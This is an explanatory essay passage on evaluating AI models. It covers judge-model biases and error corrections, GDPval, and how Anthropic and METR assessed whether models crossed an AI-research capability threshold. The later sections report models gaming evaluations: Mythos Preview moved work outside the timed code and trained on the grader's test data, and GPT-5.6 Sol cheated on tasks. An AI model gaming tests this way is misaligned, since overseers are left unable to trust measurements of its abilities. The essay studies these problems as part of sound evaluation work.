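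Human experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executives' decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to grade open-ended tasks. It also warns that a different group of experts would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. METR had the same difficulty with its software maintainers.

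Judge models cost far less than human judges. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 verdicts from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, developers first adopted judge models because their verdicts matched people's well enough on many open-ended tasks. Developers then began using the verdicts to filter training data and to reward models in reinforcement learning.

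### Comparisons, scores and rubrics

A judge model can compare two answers and choose the better one, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. Comparisons pick up small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. A judge can instead score each answer separately. This takes only one verdict per answer, but the judge may give the same score to answers of slightly different quality, and scores tend to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

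A rubric divides the verdict into smaller questions. Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a one-page memo on whether to renew a lease. The new lease raises the annual rent from £24,000 to £30,000 and lets the tenant leave after three years. An expert writes five criteria, and a judge model checks the memo against each.

| Criterion | Points available | What the memo does | Points given |
|---|---|---|---|
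| Makes a clear recommendation | 2 | Advises renewal | 2 |
| Gives the correct rent rise (25%) | 3 | Gives 20% | 0 |
| Mentions the right to leave after three years | 3 | Mentions it | 3 |
| Names a risk of renewing | 1 | Names falling sales | 1 |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Fits | 1 |

The memo gets 7 out of 10. The model divided the £6,000 rise by the new rent instead of the old one. A judge who was asked only for an overall impression might miss that mistake in a well-written memo. The owner can also see where the memo lost points and check whether the judge was right.

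The expert still had to choose the criteria and their weights. If the memo had invented a legal right to a refund, it would have lost no points, because no criterion covers that. A model trained on the rubric could also earn the point for naming a risk by putting the same sentence in every memo.

### GDPval's professional tasks

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval uses expert comparisons as its main measure and a judge model as a cheaper substitute. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

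For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional. OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model and had three experts grade each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time, or less if experts ranked several models' work together.

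OpenAI tested seven models for the launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did particularly well on appearance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are a baseline and don't show what models can do now.

A score of 47.6% also doesn't mean that a model could do nearly half of a professional's job. The tasks leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues, using proprietary software or knowing things nobody has written down. The prompt supplies all the context, which people often have to find for themselves at work. Models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context.

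The experts' verdicts also depended on presentation. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, including the layout. The prompt removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A client who needs readable slides would consider this a real improvement, but someone using GDPval to measure legal or financial reasoning should not count it as one.

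OpenAI could not completely hide from the experts which model had done the work. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes named itself. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have guessed which model they were judging. OpenAI also competes on the benchmark it designed, although a competitor's model came first.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human work with work from stronger and stronger models. That would keep the comparisons informative, but a win would no longer show that a model had matched a professional.

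### The automated grader's 66%

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues counted a win for the model being graded as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between two graders' verdicts from 1. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

The five-point gap looks small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The experts' agreement rate was 20.8 points above that and the automated grader's was 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as much.

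Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. As with Chatbot Arena's visitors and the Berkeley students, some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most of the verdicts are the same.

The automated grader agreed less with experts about work by the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Work of similar quality is harder for anyone to compare, which would also lower agreement. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work by other companies' models, which self-preference explains better than difficulty alone.

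OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for the automated grader because, for example, the grader had no internet access and could run only Python. OpenAI still recommends expert grading.

### Order, length and self-preference

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) lists several errors that researchers have found in judge models. The judges tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. They prefer longer answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality, and their choices depend on the order in which the options appear.

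Order bias is the easiest of these biases to correct. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always appears first gains 10 percentage points. An evaluator can ask for each verdict twice, with the order reversed, and average the results, which doubles the computation. Reversing the order doesn't correct for length bias or self-preference, because an answer's length and author are the same in either position. Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such bias and correct for each.

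A developer can also exploit a judge deliberately. In 2024, researchers showed that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could win most comparisons on a popular automatic benchmark. No developer would sell a model that did this, but training can produce models that please a judge in milder ways that are harder to notice.

Newer judges have similar faults. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still lists sensitivity to order and to the wording of instructions among their systematic errors. *EuroExec* tested one leading model as a judge and found the behaviour earlier studies had described. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that published studies report errors in the same directions across model families. A second judge from another company may therefore remove self-preference but leave the bias towards longer answers.

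*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also shows how hard it is to check a judge independently. Human experts scored only 15 of the study's 54 code samples. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the study's agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge, and it can be more accurate and less prone to common biases than a leading general model. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask how long such a judge remains useful. It learned from the answers of older models, and newer models may make mistakes that were not in its training data.

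### Correcting a judge's error rates

An evaluator can correct a judge's overall score without knowing why the judge goes wrong. People first grade a sample of the answers, called a calibration set, to measure how often the judge accepts good and bad ones. The correction is the same as for maintainers who sometimes misjudge a patch:

m = (A − b) / (a − b)

Here A is the share of answers the judge accepts, m is the share that are actually good, a is the chance that the judge accepts a good answer, and b is the chance that it accepts a bad one.

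Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and 60 of 100 answers are good. It accepts 54 good answers and 8 bad ones, so it accepts 62% of all answers. The correction gives (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), which is 60%, the true share of good answers.

The raw score is only slightly wrong here, but the error would be larger for a very weak or very strong model. With these error rates, a model with no good answers would score 20% and a perfect one 90%. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) points to growing evidence that some apparent plateaus in benchmark scores come from judges' errors rather than limits on what models can do. With this judge, scores would appear to stall at 90% even if models made no mistakes.

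Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, which they treated as the truth. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. But the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

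The correction for a judge's errors can also depend heavily on a few human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, it wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, an error rate of 3.2%. If it called 5% of some larger group similar, the correction would put the true share at about 2%. With one error instead of three, the corrected share would be more than 4%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this sampling error, but they assume the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

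### When the error rates change

Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their correction works even if the share of good answers changes after calibration, as long as the judge still accepts the same proportion of good answers and the same proportion of bad ones. Training a model against the judge can change these proportions.

Suppose a developer uses the judge in the example as a reward. The model learns to make its bad answers more persuasive, and the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 20%. Sixty of every 100 answers are still good. The judge accepts 54 good answers and 16 bad ones, so the raw score rises from 62% to 70%. The old correction, which still assumes the judge accepts 20% of bad answers, gives (0.70 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 71%.

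The answers have not improved, but the corrected score has risen by 11 points, more than the raw score's 8. Dividing by 0.7 compensates for the judge blurring real differences, but it also magnifies false gains. More verdicts from the judge would not fix this, so the developer needs people to grade a new sample from the trained model. With the new error rate they find, the corrected score would return to (0.70 − 0.4)/0.5, or 60%. Human judges are susceptible to the same problem. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also accepted more wrong answers after RLHF.

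A judge can have different error rates for the different models it grades, even when nobody has trained a model against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Fiedler had two judge models grade the answers and estimated the difference in accuracy in several ways.

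One of these was prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average score by the average difference between human and judge scores on a labelled sample. If a judge accepts 62% of all answers, and in a sample of 100 it accepts 61 while people accept 58, the simplest version estimates that people would accept 62 − 3, or 59%, of all answers. Fiedler used a refined version with separate labels for each model. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

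| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the correction made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in a false conclusion. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model higher but greatly overestimated its lead.

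These judges could barely tell Gemma's good biology answers from its bad ones. The difference between a and b was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers. Fiedler chose biology as an extreme case to contrast with maths. But the shared correction also failed in maths, where it put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind even though the models were almost equal.

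Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates differ. This would have given a clear warning in biology. But it requires human labels for every model, which loses much of the reduction in labelling work that made a shared correction attractive.

### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge model can save if the evaluator insists on an unbiased result. They assumed that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the evaluator picks answers to label at random, and that judge verdicts are available in any quantity. If ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores, the judge can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

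τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

500 human labels plus the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone when τ is 2. An unlimited number of verdicts can't raise τ above 2.

Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so τ is at most 2. These conditions usually hold when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge, on a task where grading an answer is about as hard as producing one.

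The limit arises because a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The judge might reject all ten wrong answers and ten right ones, so that only half its rejections are correct. In that case τ is 1.8. If it instead rejects five wrong answers and five right ones, τ is only about 1.25, and an evaluator who needed 1,000 human labels without the judge would still need about 800 with it.

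In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving, τ, for several judges on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, τ exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. For many pairs of judge and model, it was well below 2. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades, which can stay the same when newer models replace both.

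A language model judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but in the worst case a judge with that agreement rate could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. The rate alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

A weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the key, a model loses a mark when it is right and the judge is wrong, and gains one when both are wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, although A answered only 85 questions correctly and B answered 90.

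### Where judge models work well

The theorem allows larger savings when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on τ rises from 2 to 4. A judge with a good rubric may be this accurate, because checking whether a memo gives the rent rise as 25% is easier than writing the memo. Dorner and colleagues also note that many companies use weaker models to save money, and a leading model can judge those more efficiently.

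Lee and colleagues found that a judge's usefulness also depends on the task. They compared their corrected estimates of a model's quality with estimates from the same human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges made the corrected estimate more precise than the labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to do so. When half the answers are good, their formula requires a judge that is correct about 85% of the time on both good and bad answers. Prediction-powered inference is less demanding, because it also uses the human labels as direct evidence about the model.

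*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found in a ranking experiment that correcting a cheap judge's bias usually cost less than using a leading model to reach the same accuracy. The leading model was worth the extra money only for finding the last few of the top-ranked items, and even then the whole job cost about 42 cents.

Consistency is another advantage, though a qualified one. A judge model does not get tired or leave the project, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found that rerunning its tests usually changed the result by at most one case. But individual verdicts can be less stable than the total. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the judge's probability of preferring a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of the pairs. Two verdicts drawn separately for one of those pairs would differ at least 32% of the time. An evaluator can make the results repeatable by always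 recording the more probable verdict, but this hides the judge's uncertainty.

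## Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold

A developer can check a judge model by asking people to grade some of the same answers. No similar check exists for whether a new model has become dangerous, because the only conclusive test would be to let the harm happen. Several developers have therefore set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are necessary. Before a major release, the developer has to decide whether the model has reached one.

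One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can do AI research by themselves. Anthropic used to rely largely on scored tasks to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. By February 2026 its newest model could do almost all of these tasks, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

### Replacing an entry-level researcher

Anthropic worries that models able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk can't keep up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanied the model, lists three levels of ability. A model reaches the lowest, a checkpoint, when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It reaches the next, AI R&D-4, when it can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the highest, AI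 R&D-5, when it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a certain standard of security against theft of the model, which it already did. It would also have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

One team at Anthropic writes a report on each model's abilities and another team criticises it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then decide whether the model has crossed a safety threshold.

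### Tasks that could rule a model out

Anthropic called its research tasks "rule-out" evaluations because they can show that a model is unable to replace a researcher, but not that it is able to. A researcher has to be able to speed up code and train small models, so a model that can't do these things can't replace one. A model that can do them may still fail at something the tasks leave out, such as planning a week's work.

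People had used judgement to set the pass marks. In one task, the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a person would need an hour to make it 4 times as fast, 8 hours to make it 200 times as fast and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Anthropic set a pass mark of 0.6 for its second suite, a group of small research projects, and acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance was subjective.

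The table shows results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's next major model. The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long a person would need to reach each mark.

| Task | Mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (times as fast) | 300 (40 hours) | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
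| Speeding up language model training (times as fast) | 4 (4–8 hours) | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (% of complex tests passed) | 90 (40 hours) | 69.4 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| Second suite (overall score) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.5 had already narrowly passed the second suite. Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5 at speeding up the kernel with Anthropic's standard scaffold, but made it 427 times as fast with an experimental one. The score therefore depended heavily on the tools around the model, so a low score might only have meant that nobody had found the right tools yet.

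Opus 4.6 stayed below one mark for the lower checkpoint, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified when the mark was 22.5. That same month, OpenAI told developers to stop using this benchmark, partly because its tests rejected correct solutions. Anthropic had selected problems it considered valid, though, and the result mattered little because the company had already met its obligations for the checkpoint.

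### Eleven, three and two

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later, more capable frontier model, so that following its own policy would not depend on difficult and subjective assessments. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi called the choice to keep that model at its existing safety level "a non-trivial decision".

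Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It surveyed 16 technical staff instead, mainly asking whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Previous surveys focused on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and people who maintain its infrastructure. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about it.

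Eleven respondents thought a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible". Several had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final result was 0 out of 16.

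Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would stop it from ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold. It expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers, from staff in most areas of the company's research.

The respondents' comments were more informative than the count. They reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, missed consequences that tests didn't cover and lost track of context in large codebases. They also said it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help, and several thought it already had the "raw power" for the job. A developer could turn comments like these into new tests, but couldn't do that with the count alone.

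Anthropic called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It concluded that this model had not crossed the threshold, but still wrote the sabotage report, which was much of what crossing it would have required. *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi) concluded that the release was right but that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

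### METR's objections

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, using the survey questions and other documents that Anthropic had not published.

The lowest answer a respondent could give to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box. METR considered this a significant problem because Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

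The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level that crossing the threshold would have triggered. Staff read at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it plausible that this wording nudged people towards answers that made the model look less capable.

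METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Following up with only one side can bias a result even without any pressure. Suppose 4 out of 16 people believe a model qualifies and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people then tick yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, the three who made a mistake correct their answers. Nobody contacts the believer who ticked no by mistake, so the final count is three believers instead of four.

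One of the five respondents never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it was therefore inaccurate to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its summary, METR describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one.

METR also doubted that staff could estimate AI's effect on their work, because developers in its 2025 trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. It doubted even more that staff could judge how much a model they had used only briefly would improve with better tools. It considered the small sample a minor problem by comparison.

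METR's other objections were to the argument itself. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate progress without replacing researchers completely, for example if models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose what to study.

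METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgement largely on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It also drew on some unpublished information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion without this other evidence.

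### What 0 out of 16 can show

Suppose Anthropic had picked its 16 respondents at random from a large technical staff. If a share p of that staff would say yes, the chance that nobody in the sample says yes is

(1 − p)¹⁶

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 17%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing. Excluding the respondent who never answered directly raises the limit to 18%, and counting that person as a yes raises it to 26%.

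In their first answers, 5 out of 16 people (31%) thought a replacement was likely or already possible. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 59%, but it is only a guide because Anthropic didn't choose its sample at random. The follow-up conversations mattered more than this uncertainty.

The 17% is an upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes, not the probability that the model can do the job. If all 16 respondents had put that probability at 40%, they would all have ticked "<50%", and Anthropic would still have reported 0 out of 16. The limit also doesn't account for a mistake the whole staff share. A larger survey would tighten this limit, but it wouldn't help if everyone had used the same tools and nobody knew what a better scaffold could do.

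### The terms of METR's access

METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. The two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the text before publication. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could disclose that it had done so, but Anthropic removed nothing.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR says the process was still a pilot and that it wants to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. An unused veto can still make a reviewer more cautious, though METR did publish the finding that the evidence was inadequate.

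METR wrote one review of the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. These changes would make the report's description of the survey more accurate without improving the survey itself.

### A new threshold for Mythos Preview

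Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic summarises as compressing two years of progress into one.

The new threshold is closer to the old AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were judged against different standards. A model could replace every entry-level researcher without crossing the new threshold. Anthropic kept its earlier concern about risks from misaligned models but moved it into a separate category, which it accepted already applied to Mythos Preview. The new wording also partly addresses METR's point about acceleration without full automation.

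Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had with Opus 4.6, but it didn't talk to them. METR's objections to the earlier follow-ups, which Anthropic received two weeks before it published the card, may have influenced that decision.

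The first answers for the two models were very similar. Five of 16 respondents gave Opus 4.6 at least an even chance, and five of 18 did the same for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic considered the newer model a striking improvement. The questions and the respondents may have differed, and both samples are small. But someone who saw only the published results, 0 of 16 and then 5 of 18, would think staff opinion had changed much more than it had.

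Anthropic gave less weight to the survey than it had before. Its main reason for ruling out that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold was that it used the model extensively every day and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic considered the decision informed but acknowledged that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

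Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, an employee found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, and errors remained after the employee had twice asked it to check its facts. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise the examples, and people then vetted them. The examples show that the model makes such mistakes, but not how often it makes them or how often a new employee would.

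Anthropic also tried a numerical check, reasoning that models doing AI research can't have doubled the pace of AI progress if progress has not sped up. But Mythos Preview's scores were above the previous trend, so the check could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic then had to judge why progress had been so fast, and it attributed the gains to causes other than AI-assisted research.

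It held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". It also acknowledged that its capability assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgement, and called reports from internal users "not necessarily reliable".

### Sustained acceleration

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one, so Anthropic could largely rely on its earlier assessment. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic presented both the trend in a combined benchmark score and measures of its internal research.

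In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold again. Webull, an investment platform, reported that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe it had doubled the pace. The company had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests were saturating. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also noted that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with "noticeably less conviction".

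Anthropic published two more cards in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below the company's human researchers and found that it was accelerating research in line with current trends. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Both cards mention outside testing consistent with these conclusions, which METR carried out for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

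Applying the "2×" test takes several judgements, although it sounds objective. Someone has to decide how long an acceleration must last to be sustained, and how to combine progress on different abilities into one pace. They also have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which is difficult because no comparable company has stopped using AI, and METR had already found that individual developers were reluctant to work without it. Anthropic cannot infer the acceleration from its staff's productivity either. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median respondent thought AI had doubled their output, but Anthropic expects doubling everyone's output to speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

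METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, with a plausible range from about 1.2 to 2.6. A figure of 2 is well within that range, so Anthropic may have little room left before the threshold. But METR measured something narrower than the threshold covers, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it.

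### An index that Claude helps to calculate

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

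By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of the working time that research used to take, and Claude now did that part instantly, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast, unless AI also sped up the rest. The index could also rise without much acceleration if staff gave Claude tasks they would otherwise have left undone.

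Anthropic used its own models to rate its AI R&D work, based on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Judge models tend to favour their own answers, and Claude may have written some of the records that describe what it did. The resulting errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but they could matter if a later decision depended on whether the true figure was 45% or 55%.

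The same problem had come up with the older tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results, often under time pressure. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could in theory influence how its abilities were measured. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals of its own.

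### The limits of METR's time horizon

METR had two main outside reasons for accepting the conclusion about Opus 4.6, and both were weaker for later models. One was that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any report of dangerous automation. Mythos Preview had no such record because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for cybersecurity work.

The other was METR's own testing, including its time horizon. METR gives a model a range of tasks and measures how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simple form is

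P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which P is one half.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but for an early version of Mythos Preview it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR has too few long tasks to measure longer horizons and regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

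For example, suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but the estimate depends on how steep the curve is beyond that point, where there are no tasks. The formula gives a horizon of 40 hours if k is 1.5, 64 hours if k is 1, and 116 hours if k is 0.7. Running the same tasks again wouldn't show which estimate is right. METR would need longer tasks, and people with the right skills would have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

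METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It completes 8 honestly, cheats in 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. With k at 1, the horizon would be about 11, 21 or 37 hours. The 11-hour figure may be too low, because a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to do the work properly. The 37-hour figure may be too high, because cheating shows only that the model could get past the scoring program.

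Anthropic ran into the same problem in its own tasks. In one, Mythos Preview moved its calculations outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the attempts it had flagged from the final scores, and people checked all the highest-scoring attempts.

The time horizon is still an objective test, but the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than 20-fold depending on the scoring rule, and two of the three were far above the range that METR considers reliable. An outsider checking a developer's judgement would first have to decide which estimate to use.

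*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It adds that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

### OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases

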